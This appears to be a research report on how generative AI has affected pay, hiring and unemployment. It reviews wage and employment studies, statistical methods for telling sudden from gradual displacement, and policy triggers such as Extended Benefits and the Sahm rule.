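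The revised study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), follows pay to December 2024. It covers 11 exposed occupations and uses survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. AI users' earnings did not change relative to those of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2% in either direction. The result also holds for daily users and for people who report large productivity gains. Most of these workers negotiate pay every year, so employers had about two chances to adjust it. There was no significant effect even in occupations where pay is set flexibly.

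Some AI users earned more by changing occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. People often get a raise when they change jobs, so AI may not account for all of the difference. Too few users switched to affect the average, and the data end before AI agents came into wide use.

### Starting pay and the 4.2% figure

Employers can change pay for new hires more easily than for existing staff, so a fall in demand should appear in starting pay first. Imas and colleagues cite a 4.2% drop in starting pay, but *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), the source of the figure, reports it only for junior positions.

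Azar and his co-authors used Revelio Labs' data on US industries such as finance, information and professional services. They compared jobs within the same firm and year, adjusting for remote work and local labor markets. The table shows how much starting pay fell in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure relative to those at the 10th.

| Positions | Average since ChatGPT's release | 2026 (to June) |
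|---|---|---|
| All | −5.8% | −10.8% |
| Junior | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −2.5% | −3.2% |
| Senior | −1.8% (not significant) | −1.8% (not significant) |

These are relative falls, so actual pay may have risen. The fall across all positions is larger than the fall at any single level, so lower pay within levels cannot fully explain it. Exposed employers may have shifted hiring toward lower-paid positions, or the difference may come from how the researchers weighted the data. The breakdown by level also leaves out top executives.

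If pay had dropped once in 2023 and then held steady, the total decline by 2026 would be close to the average. If pay had fallen steadily since 2022, the total decline by 2026 would be about 1.6 times the average. The actual figure is about 1.9 times the average for all positions and 1.8 times for junior ones. By this rough calculation, the decline was gradual and may have sped up, although the 2026 data cover only half a year.

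Official statistics do not show the same acceleration. In the US government's occupational wage survey, Azar and colleagues found that median hourly pay in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower in relative terms in 2024 and 4.9% lower in 2025, with no clear change in employment. The pay estimates depend heavily on the weights used to make exposed and less exposed occupations comparable. Without them, the average effect is about a quarter as large.

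The Stanford economists found no such pattern in starting pay. One reason may be that Revelio estimates most starting salaries from job advertisements, self-reported pay, visa applications and a government survey, whereas ADP records what employers pay. But advertised pay, which Revelio observes directly, had also fallen by 2026, by 8.7%, so estimation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The studies also define "junior" differently. Azar and colleagues use job level, and starting pay in their junior positions fell most for people over 40, whom a comparison of young hires leaves out. But the Stanford study found slightly faster growth in starting pay for older hires in exposed jobs, so age doesn't fully explain the difference.

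Other estimates are inconclusive. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* puts the relative fall in new hires' earnings at 2.7%, with a margin of error from a 6% fall to a rise of just under 1%. An earlier version of the Revelio study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compared whole firms instead of occupations within firms and found falls of 6.3% for junior positions and 5.9% for mid-level ones. The corresponding averages in the newer version are 4.2% and 2.5%.

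In Britain, pay in occupations more exposed to AI was already falling relative to pay in less exposed ones before ChatGPT's release. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) combines exposure scores from nine AI models with household survey data. The pay gap had been narrowing since 2017, and the trend did not break around the release. From 2023 to early 2026, hourly pay in an occupation near the 81st percentile of exposure, relative to one near the 29th, was about 2% lower than in 2022.

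### Fewer chances to leave

Pay can fall without layoffs if workers have fewer good jobs to move to. Azar and colleagues measured the share of workers who move directly to another employer in a given year. After ChatGPT's release, this share fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points in highly exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, or about 29% of its earlier level. Moves into long-term joblessness did not change significantly.

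They also estimated how strongly workers respond to pay when they decide whether to leave. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, 1% higher pay used to reduce departures by about 5.2%. After ChatGPT's release, it reduced them by only about 2.9%. A textbook formula turns this response into a measure of employers' power over pay:

gap between the value of a worker's output and her pay, as a share of pay = 1 ÷ (2 × response).

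The gap rises from about 10% of pay to 17%. The researchers present this as an illustration because it ignores factors such as bargaining and differences between workers. They also note that the weaker response could arise because firms want fewer people for exposed tasks or have become choosier about whom they hire.

This kind of erosion would be gradual and could continue without any fall in employment. It would also make workers more vulnerable to a later drop in demand, because they would have fewer other jobs to move to.

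### Few direct measures of inequality within occupations

The government's wage survey reports the 10th and 90th percentiles of pay in each occupation, but economists have rarely used them to study generative AI. Most studies of gaps within occupations compare workers by seniority, experience or skill.

The gap between junior and senior pay appears to be widening in the Revelio data. Across the whole sample, typical starting pay for senior positions is about 2.8 times that for junior ones. If junior pay fell by 7.5% and senior pay by 1.8%, the ratio would rise to almost 3.0. Fortune (2026) reports that J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also found a growing pay premium for experience in AI-exposed occupations. He argues that if AI were simply automating these jobs, both pay and employment should decline.

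Skill with AI may be another source of inequality. Azar and colleagues found that people who listed generative-AI skills on their professional profiles had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than comparable hires without them. But starting pay fell in jobs where these skills became more common. People who list these skills may also be better paid for other reasons.

By contrast, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), a study of job advertisements from 2018 to 2024, finds that the pay gain associated with AI exposure shrinks as education rises, which lowers the premium for education. That fits the prediction that AI makes skilled work easier for less skilled people.

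These results are compatible if AI narrows output gaps among people doing the same task, while employers pay beginners less because AI can do more of what beginners do. The customer-support study could not detect lower pay for people the company never hired. Researchers would need to track both the 90/10 ratio and the number of beginners in each occupation to see which effect is larger.

### How a flat average can mislead

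Average pay can rise even when every remaining employee takes a pay cut. If 15 of the insurer's 20 beginners leave and are not replaced, average pay rises from $31.60 to $33.65 an hour and the 90/10 ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.6, even though no remaining employee's pay has changed. If the insurer also cuts everyone's pay by 5%, the average is $31.97, still slightly above the original $31.60.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* reports this kind of shift in the United States, where the full-time workforce in exposed occupations became older and more educated. The Stanford economists partly avoid the problem by following people who stay with one employer, but this excludes anyone who left because of poor pay or a layoff.

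Employers are also reluctant to cut pay in dollars, so if the amount they are willing to pay falls suddenly, real pay may still decline slowly, through inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year and an employer freezes salaries, real pay takes more than five years to fall by 15%. For existing staff, a gradual decline in pay is therefore weak evidence that demand for their work declined gradually. The Stanford economists give this reluctance as one possible explanation for the small changes in pay. Another is that AI is removing easy tasks in some occupations and expert tasks in others, with opposite effects on pay.

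Base salary also leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares. These are largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI. If a programmer earns $150,000 in salary and $50,000 in bonuses and shares, a 40% cut to her bonuses and shares lowers her total pay by 10% without changing the base salary recorded in the payroll data.

### Freelance platforms

Online platforms such as Upwork connect customers with self-employed writers, programmers, translators and designers. Each project has its own price, and a customer who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting work. A sudden fall in demand should appear on these platforms sooner than in payroll records because there are no salaries or notice periods to slow the adjustment.

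*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, by Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), found that in the first months after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in exposed occupations completed about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than other freelancers. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), found that within eight months of the release, job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that requires manual skills.

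The numbers differ partly because they measure different things. The number of jobs posted can fall sharply while the freelancers who win work lose less, especially if many of the missing posts would have drawn few serious offers or gone to newcomers.

The decline was fast, but these averages don't show whether it was sudden or gradual. An average fall of 21% over eight months could be an immediate drop that held, or a steady slide from zero to 42%. Even an immediate drop might not be a threshold effect, because ChatGPT's release greatly changed what customers could get from AI at almost no cost.

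Some kinds of work may have declined abruptly while others changed little. Suppose 21 of every 100 writing jobs are simple product descriptions, and customers stop posting them once a chatbot can write them. If the other 79 continue as before, total posts fall by only 21% even though one kind of work has disappeared. Imas and colleagues report that the remaining listings shifted toward complex work, which fits this explanation.

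A shift toward complex work also makes average prices misleading. Suppose a platform has 60 simple jobs at $50 and 40 complex ones at $200, for an average of $110. If half the simple jobs disappear and prices fall to $40 for simple jobs and $190 for complex ones, the average price rises to about $126, even though freelancers' total earnings fall by 20%, from $11,000 to $8,800. Prices for the same kind of work, together with total earnings, are better evidence than the average price.

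Competition among freelancers could also lower their pay. In the Beijing job advertisements, greater AI exposure was linked to sharply lower pay in the occupations with the most competition for jobs. Freelance writing and translation are easy to enter, so AI could bring in more freelancers while customers need fewer.

Newer evidence on freelancers is scarcer. When Imas and colleagues summarized the research in October 2026, they still relied on the two early studies, which predate agents that can complete a whole programming project. If those agents set off a threshold effect, posts for one kind of work should hold steady, then fall within weeks of a modest improvement in AI or a small price cut. Platforms record every post and payment by date and category, so they could test this without waiting for government statistics.

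## What the statistics can and cannot detect

Most signs that AI has reduced demand for labor come from narrow groups, such as beginners, new hires and freelancers. Economists who study the whole US workforce mostly find no clear effect. AI may have displaced few people, or the data may be too imprecise to show the displacement.

### Studies that find no clear effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations in which Americans work, reasoning that any major restructuring by AI would change it. Its 2025 report found no unusual change. The latest edition, with data through the first quarter of 2026, compares occupations exposed to AI with a group of less exposed ones, weighted to resemble them in earlier years. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that this comparison puts AI's effect on the average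 exposed occupation's share of national employment at about zero, give or take 0.008 percentage points.

Bharat Chandar, who worked on the Stanford payroll study, followed employment in occupations exposed to AI to early 2025. According to an overview from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), his results and the Budget Lab's both show at most small changes.

*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) found that between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. People in exposed occupations were not leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed work more often than before. Four other exposure measures gave much the same results, though on two of the measures, both based on language models' ratings of tasks, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 points more among exposed workers than among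 others.

SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* extends the same calculation to 2026. Unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. The gap between these increases has shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08 in about a year. AI could have narrowed the gap, but so could chance or a weaker market for office workers.

At Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30% who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method would detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%. They also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to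 start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant.

These four studies all use the same household survey, the Current Population Survey. An unusual sample would affect all of them, so they do not independently confirm one another.

Unemployment rises much more when jobs are lost suddenly than when the same number are lost gradually. Meng and Chen assume that 45% of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month. Suppose an occupation loses 10% of its jobs evenly over 40 months, and everyone who loses a job becomes unemployed. Each month, 0.25% of the workforce becomes unemployed, but most of them soon find work or stop looking, so the unemployment rate settles only about 0.25 ÷ 0.45, or 0.56 percentage points, higher, an increase too small for the Anthropic study to detect. If the same 10% lost their jobs in a single month,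 the unemployment rate would rise by ten points.

The lack of such a spike is good evidence that there has been no sudden wave of layoffs across exposed occupations as a whole. It is weak evidence against slow displacement, and even weaker evidence against a fall in hiring, because the survey records no occupation for graduates who have never worked.

Averaging over a long period can also hide a recent jump. Anthropic's main estimate is the average change in the gap since November 2022. If exposed workers' unemployment had risen by three points in the last three of 39 months, the average would have risen by only 0.23 points. Economists looking for a sudden change have to examine the gap month by month, although the monthly figures are less precise.

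### How much job loss the null results allow

Meng and Chen worked out how much displacement could have happened without these studies noticing. Their benchmark is "full conversion", in which every hour that workers save by using AI becomes an hour of lost employment. In the surveys they use, workers save about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend with AI. They assume that

change in log employment = −q × share of work time done with AI,

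so q is 0.36 under full conversion. An occupation that does a tenth of its work with AI would then lose about 3.6% of its jobs.

They re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison from the survey's raw data. From 2022 to early 2026, employment grew 1.3% more in exposed occupations than in the comparison group, with a confidence interval from 5.0% less to 7.6% more. A 5.0% shortfall, the worst case in that interval, corresponds to a q of 0.39. This implies that exposed occupations do about 12.8 percentage points more of their work with AI than the others (5.0 ÷ 0.39). Full conversion, which corresponds to a q of 0.36, would therefore have produced a shortfall of about 4.6% (12.8 × 0.36). The interval includes both that shortfall and zero, so the survey data cannot be used to tell full conversion from no effect. Chandar's comparison does not exclude full conversion either, because its upper bound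 for q is 0.45 and full conversion corresponds to 0.35.

The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is small. In an earlier calculation, Meng and Chen did exclude full conversion after removing the trend from 2015 to 2019. When they raised the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost two million, the bound moved to 0.38 and they could no longer exclude it.

Their calculation depends on several assumptions:

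- An hour of AI use has the same effect on jobs in every occupation. A threshold effect would break this assumption, because AI use would do little below the threshold and a lot above it.
- Time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Full conversion would be excluded if AI time rose at least 10% more steeply than that. Across 22 broad occupation groups it rises less than a quarter as steeply, which would make the null results even less informative.
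- Displaced workers do not move into the comparison occupations, and the two groups would otherwise have grown equally.
- The people who answered the surveys about AI use resemble those in the employment data.

Meng and Chen also state that they chose some of their settings after seeing the results.

Job losses could exceed the share of work time that AI saves, since an employer might close a whole department after AI saved only some of its time. But the interval is evidence against a collapse. If a threshold effect had removed 15% of jobs across all the exposed occupations by early 2026, the survey would probably have detected it.

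The government's occupational wage survey is inconclusive. Across 686 occupations, those with more AI use grew slightly more slowly from May 2022 to May 2025 than others in the same broad group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% for a result like this to rule out full conversion. When Meng and Chen compare all the occupations together instead of within broad groups, they find a clear decline of about 2.7% for each standard deviation of AI use. However, the same comparison already showed a decline of 1.6% between 2016 and 2019.

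Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish data rule out that workplaces encouraging AI use lost more than about 0.36% of their jobs through cuts among young workers. Meng and Chen estimate that staff at these workplaces saved an additional 1% or so of their working time compared with staff elsewhere. If that estimate is right and employment of older workers did not change, at most about a third of the extra time saved turned into job losses among young workers.

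Some studies could not have found an effect of any plausible size. Bertamini and colleagues related an index of AI hiring to employment growth in a panel of countries with 144 observations. Even in the best case, they could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.70 points of annual employment growth for each standard deviation of the index, which is more than anyone has documented for earlier waves of automation. They also ran 200 variants of the analysis, and 198 gave a negative estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because 192 of the variants make small changes to the same regression.

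### Why a sudden drop may not show for months

When a survey counts *n* people of some kind, chance makes the count wrong by about 1 ÷ √n of its size, or about 2.6% for a count of 1,500. Checking whether a gap has opened between two groups takes four counts, one for each group before and after. The squares of independent errors add, so if each count is 1,500, the error in the change is √4 × 2.6%, or about 5.2%.

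Suppose employment in the exposed group suddenly falls by 5% while the other group stays the same. That fall is about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large in about a third of comparisons. Economists usually look for a change of at least two standard errors, which here is a fall of about 10%.

| Respondents in each group | Error in one count | Error in the change in the gap | Drop equal to two standard errors |
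|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 17% | 34% | 68% |
| 1,500 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 10% |
| 15,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 60,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The top row is close to what the household survey provides for the groups that matter most. In a typical month, the survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that its estimates for such groups often change by 20% or more from one month to the next.

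Averaging several months makes the estimate more precise. With five months before the drop and five after it, the error in the example would fall from 5.2% to about 2.3% if every month had new respondents. But households stay in the survey for four months in a row, so neighboring months include many of the same people, and the economist would need more months to reach that precision. Once she has averaged enough months to make the 5% drop statistically clear, she can no longer easily tell whether it happened in one month or over five.

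### Payroll records and the census survey disagree

Payroll records are large enough to make sampling error small, but they are not a random sample of the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap that the Stanford economists measured among young workers widened by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey. The survey's confidence interval runs from a widening of 5.5 points to a narrowing of 1.1. The payroll figure is far outside that range, so sampling error in the survey does not explain the difference.

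The economists tried several adjustments. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the payroll data, left the gap at 1.9 points. Removing the weights that make the survey's respondents represent the population raised it to 4.2. About nine points remained unexplained.

The mix of industries seems to explain little. Professional services, information and finance employ 34% of the young workers in the payroll sample and 22% in the survey. By a rough calculation, weighting the payroll gap within each industry by the survey's industry mix shrinks the total gap by only about two points.

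The weights matter most in education, health care and public administration, where the two sources differ most. The number of young workers in the least exposed jobs in these industries fell by 12% with the weights but rose by 5% without them. The Census Bureau revised the population estimates behind the 2024 weights, largely to improve its count of immigrants, and it advises users to compare percentages between years rather than totals.

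A revision like this can also make a threshold harder to date, because it can create a jump in measured employment that doesn't reflect a change in actual employment. New question wording can cause a similar jump in measured AI use. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI at all, rather than only whether they used it to produce goods and services. The share of firms reporting AI use has roughly doubled since August 2025, to about 20%, but an unknown part of that rise reflects the new question.

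### Testing for a break at an unknown date

Suppose an economist has 60 months of data on the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, relative to other occupations. If she chooses a date before looking at the data, she can compare the averages before and after it, and a test statistic above about 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. But if she picks the date with the biggest drop, the statistic will often exceed 3.8 even when the data are pure noise.

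Donald Andrews published a solution in 1993. An economist using his method calculates the statistic for every possible month, leaving out roughly the first and last 15%, and keeps the largest value. Because the method searches many dates, that value must pass a higher threshold, about 8.7. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure finds the best dates for one break, two breaks and so on, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit enough to justify including it.

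A structural-break test needs a long data series with consistent definitions. It also cannot detect a very recent break, because it does not look for breaks in the first or last 15% of the series. With 60 months of data, that rules out the last nine months, which may matter most.

Frank and colleagues applied a Bai–Perron test to the monthly risk of claiming unemployment benefits in each fifth of occupations, ranked by exposure to AI. All five groups show a break in April 2020, when the pandemic began. Only the three most exposed groups show another break, between April and June 2023. This is some evidence of a sudden change after ChatGPT's release. But the researchers required at least 12 months between breaks and their data end in October 2025, so they could not have found a break in the final year, when AI agents were spreading.

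The main danger is that a test for sudden breaks can detect one in a gradual decline. If employment falls in a straight line from 100 to 80 over five years, a single drop from 95 to 85 halfway through accounts for 75% of the variation. A test that allows only sudden changes would show a strong break in the middle, even though the decline was steady. Economists can avoid this by letting each period have its own slope, but they then need more data to distinguish a jump from a change in slope. Frank and colleagues found that exposed workers' advantage was already shrinking in early 2022, so the break they found in 2023 could be the middle of a gradual decline.

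The Stanford economists trace their gap month by month but do not report a test for a structural break in it. Anyone could run one, since they publish the occupation-level results every month. Hiring would be a better series to test than headcount, because an abrupt cut in hiring changes only the rate at which headcount grows or shrinks.

### Testing for a threshold in exposure or use

Bruce Hansen's threshold regression searches for a cutoff in something other than time, such as the share of an occupation's work done with AI. For a candidate cutoff γ, it fits two lines:

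change in employment = a₁ + b₁ × AI use, where AI use is at most γ,

change in employment = a₂ + b₂ × AI use, where AI use is above γ.

The economist tries each possible threshold γ and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Splitting the data always improves the fit, so she then repeats the search on many artificial data sets that have no threshold. If the fit improves more in the real data than in 95% of the artificial data sets, she concludes that the threshold is probably real.

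Threshold regression needs enough observations on both sides of the cutoff, a condition that *Threshold Regression for Fixed-T Panel Data with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) traces to Hansen. If only three occupations had passed the threshold, the method could not estimate what happens beyond it. The 2026 paper adapts the method to data that cover few periods and in which a common shock, such as a rise in interest rates, affects some units more than others. Data on AI and employment have both features.

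The measure of AI also has to change over time. With the fixed 2023 scores, the regression could find only a step between kinds of occupation, like the one in the payroll data. The score in Dominski and Lee (2025), which changes as AI models improve, would suit the purpose better.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) comes close to a threshold search. It divides occupations by how much people use AI in them and by the kind of tasks they involve, then estimates how employment changed in those that rank high on both. The coefficient is −0.082 with the cutoffs at the 40th percentile, −0.115 at the median and −0.135 at the 60th percentile. To check whether the search itself had produced the result, it shuffles the employment changes among occupations 2,000 times and records the strongest result each time.

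The two measures still predict employment losses after this check. But this does not establish a threshold, because two separate, smooth declines would also produce the largest losses in occupations that rank high on both. When threshold regression misleads, it is usually because a gradually steepening curve can look like two straight lines with a break between them. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, so a slump in graduate jobs could produce a false threshold at the exposure level where those jobs begin.

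### Testing for two clusters of firms

If firms switch abruptly from people to AI, as they can in the model by Imas and colleagues, similar firms should split into light and heavy users. Hartigan's dip test can check for such a split by measuring how far the distribution of AI use is from having a single peak. Another method is to check whether two bell curves fit the distribution much better than one.

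Two equally large groups with the same bell-shaped spread produce two visible peaks only if their averages differ by more than two standard deviations. If some insurers gave AI 2% of their claims work and others gave it 92%, the two groups would be easy to separate. If the groups instead averaged 10% and 30%, with a standard deviation of 12 points in each, the combined distribution would have a single peak.

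Economists would need repeated measurements of how much AI each of several hundred similar firms uses, not just whether it uses any. The most likely false positive comes from firms that spend nothing on AI, because they form a spike at zero. Almost any new product would therefore produce two groups, even if its buyers increased their use slowly. To avoid this, researchers would test only firms that already use AI, then check whether they move quickly through the middle range of use.

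No one seems to have published such a test for AI and jobs.

### Checking whether jobs return

The only direct way to tell a jump from a tipping point is to check whether employers go back to their earlier hiring when AI becomes more expensive, less capable or unavailable to them. This requires a date on which that happened to some employers and not others, and hiring records from before and after.

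A researcher could easily conclude too soon that jobs lost to AI are gone for good. Headcount among workers aged 22 to 25 can take four years to recover from a one-year hiring freeze, so hires are a better measure. A short AI outage is a poor test, because a firm that expects its system back next month has no reason to recruit. If firms return to hiring only when AI costs 30% more than workers, a price rise that leaves it only 10% more expensive would make a reversible change look permanent.

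Researchers have not been able to run this test on AI because its price and ability have mostly moved in one direction. They have a version of it only for interest rates, where the gap among young workers kept widening after rates began to fall.

### Data that would help most

Meng and Chen recommend that organizations tracking employment also publish the hours people spend using AI in each occupation. These data would replace their assumption that time spent using AI is proportional to exposure, and would provide a measure that changes over time, which threshold regression requires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal employment data as frequent records of every job in the country, with the worker's age and occupation. Adding occupation codes to the states' wage records would supply much of that, though still with a delay.

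Data linking each firm's AI spending to its payroll would help most in telling sudden from gradual displacement. SIEPR cites an early example, a study by Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. It found that employment at firms that bought AI for their staff grew by 10% over the next two years, and that the firms that spent most per employee drove the growth. But Ramp's customers include unusually many technology firms, and growing companies are more likely both to buy software and to hire.

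*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) matches the dates on which public companies first bought OpenAI's business product with their published accounts. Other things equal, a company with twice as many employees was about 1 to 1.6 percentage points more likely to adopt in any given year, so simple comparisons of adopters with non-adopters mislead. Because company accounts give total employment without ages or occupations, they cannot show whether beginners lost out.

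ADP has workers' ages and occupations. Because outside researchers cannot identify its clients, ADP itself would have to match those clients with records of AI purchases and release only statistics for groups of firms. Economists could then find the month when each firm's AI spending passed, say, 1% of payroll, and compare its hiring of beginners in the year before and the year after with hiring at similar firms that had not yet reached that level. A relative drop within a quarter of that month would point to abrupt replacement inside firms.

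The same data would show how close together in time firms reach 1%. Spending by firms still below 1% would show how many are close to it, which employee counts cannot show.

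## Using labor-market signals to trigger policy

Economists may take years to agree on why young people's jobs have declined in occupations exposed to AI. Governments can prepare before then by passing a law with a trigger, a rule that starts a program once a published statistic reaches a stated value. Legislators debate the terms beforehand, so they don't have to draft and pass a law during a crisis. But they have to choose the statistic and the value before they know whether jobs will disappear gradually or suddenly, and a rule that suits one case can fail in the other.

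### The parts of a trigger

A state could pay unemployed people an extra 13 weeks of benefits whenever its three-month average unemployment rate is at least 6.5%, and stop when the average falls below that. In this example, the indicator is the unemployment rate, the value is 6.5%, the time window is three months, the action is the extra benefits, and the off-switch is the rule for stopping them.

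A longer time window makes a trigger slower but more reliable. If unemployment jumps from 4% to 7% in January and stays there, a single-month rule triggers on January's figure. The three-month average is 5% in January and 6% in February, so a three-month rule triggers on March's figure. But if January's 7% was a sampling error and the rate is back to 4% in February, the average never passes 5% and the state avoids a false alarm.

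If the extra benefits start and stop at the same threshold, they would also turn on and off from month to month when the average hovers between 6.4% and 6.6%. Legislators can prevent this by setting a lower value for stopping, such as 6%, or a minimum time between changes.

### Extended Benefits

Unemployment insurance in most US states pays for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970 a joint federal and state program called Extended Benefits has added more weeks in states where unemployment is high. The rule that every state must follow uses the insured unemployment rate, which the Department of Labor's *UI Report Handbook No. 401* (2019) calculates from benefit claims:

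insured rate = average weekly claimants over 13 weeks ÷ workers covered by the insurance.

As the Hawaii Department of Labor explains, a state has to pay 13 extra weeks when

insured rate ≥ 5%, and insured rate ≥ 1.2 × its average in the same 13 weeks of the previous two years.

The second condition, known as the look-back, limits the program to states where unemployment has recently risen. It also ends the extra benefits if unemployment rises and stays high. Suppose a state's insured rate jumps from 3% to 5.5% and never comes down. A year later, the average for the previous two years is 4.25%. The threshold is 1.2 times that, or 5.1%, so the benefits continue. After two years, the average is 5.5% and the threshold is 6.6%, so the benefits stop although the rate has not fallen. If AI caused a tipping point, where lost jobs do not come back, the look-back would cut off help in this way.

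States can adopt additional triggers. According to NELP's *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015), all but 12 had chosen one that starts at an insured unemployment rate of 6% with no look-back. Another uses the total unemployment rate, which also counts people who aren't claiming benefits. This trigger provides 13 weeks of benefits when that rate is at least 6.5% and at least 110% of its level in either of the previous two years, and 20 weeks when it is at least 8% and meets the same 110% condition. A state stops paying extended benefits when it no longer meets any trigger in its own law (Federal Register, 2016).

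The choice of indicator mattered during the pandemic. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020), for early December, lists a total unemployment rate of 7.0% for Arkansas, nearly double its level in each of the two previous years. But the state's extra benefits had ended on October 17 because its insured unemployment rate had fallen to 2.6%. Arizona, with total unemployment at 6.9%, was also about to lose its extra weeks. California, which had a trigger based on the total rate, was paying 20 extra weeks of benefits.

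The insured unemployment rate can fall while unemployment stays high because people who use up their regular benefits drop out of the count. An evaluation described in NASWA's *Extended Benefit Triggers* found that triggers based on the total unemployment rate reach substantially more of these people, and that the look-back period greatly affects how many get help. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation* (2013) reviews the temporary extensions that Congress has repeatedly passed in recessions. The need for so many extensions suggests that the automatic program's triggers are badly set.

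A 2025 Senate bill would replace most of the current triggers for extended unemployment benefits. According to Sen. Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), a state would pay 13 extra weeks of benefits when the three-month average of total unemployment, in the state or the nation, reaches 5.5%, or when the national average rises 0.5 points above its low of the previous 12 months. The extra weeks would increase to 26 at 6.5% unemployment, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. The bill would drop the look-back and the rule that a state must wait 13 weeks before it can start extended benefits again. People already receiving extra weeks when the rate falls would keep them until they run out.

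Another part of that bill matters more for young workers. It would pay $250 a week to graduates who have not yet been hired and to other job seekers without unemployment insurance. The payments would last 26 weeks, or longer when unemployment is high.

### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, designed her rule so that the government could send out stimulus checks automatically at the start of a recession, as she explains in a post quoted in *Thinking About the Sahm Rule* (2024). The official dating of a recession can take a year or more, which is too late to help families. Her indicator is

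signal = U − the lowest value of U in the previous 12 months,

where U is the three-month average of the national unemployment rate. A reading of at least 0.5 points means that a recession has probably begun.

The unemployment rate was 4.0% in May 2024, 4.1% in June, and 4.3% in July. The three-month average was 4.13%, which was 0.53 percentage points above its low of 3.6% a year earlier. The St. Louis Fed's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* gives the same figure. The Sahm rule had therefore indicated a recession, but none followed. The data website atpercent reports that the rule had not given a false signal since 1970, and that the economy grew 2.5% in 2024.

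Sahm warned at the time that the signal might be misleading. She pointed to workers who had left the labor force in the pandemic and to recent immigration, both of which can move the unemployment rate (Fortune, 2024). People who arrive and look for work count as unemployed until they find it, even if employers are not cutting jobs.

The Sahm rule's threshold of 0.5 is a compromise between early warning and false alarms. According to the Wikipedia article *Sahm rule*, a threshold of 0.4 would have given a month's warning of two recessions but produced two false alarms instead of one. Rounding can also determine whether the rule triggers. The analyst Mike Shedlock used unemployment rates with more decimal places and got 0.49 for July 2024. The economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez have proposed a variant that also uses job vacancies, which helps because newcomers looking for work raise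 unemployment without reducing vacancies.

For AI, the larger weakness is that the Sahm rule measures how quickly unemployment rises, not how high it is. If unemployment climbs by 0.04 points every month, the average is always 0.48 points above its level a year earlier, just below the 0.5-point trigger. Unemployment could go from 4% to 8.8% over ten years without setting off the rule. The 2025 Senate bill avoids this by using either Sahm's half-point rise or a fixed unemployment level of 5.5% as a trigger.

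### What Congress, New York and AI companies have proposed

Much of the recently proposed legislation on AI and jobs would collect information. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). According to CIO Dive, public companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off largely because of AI. MeriTalk notes that they would also report jobs left unfilled because of AI, which matters because most of the adjustment so far has come through reduced hiring. Rep. Steven Horsford and two colleagues announced a House version in *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). The Labor Department would publish the results, but no reported figure would trigger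 a program.

Since March 2025, New York has required employers that file a legally required notice of a mass layoff to mark a checkbox if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and then name the technology. The National Law Review reports that after about a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed a layoff to AI or automation. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or companies may not want to say publicly that it did. The form, like other layoff notices, also doesn't count people who were never hired.

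*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research center GovAI, reviewed six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of their provisions concern data and training. The brief expresses doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and recommends policies that could expand or contract as the effects become clearer, as policies with a trigger would.

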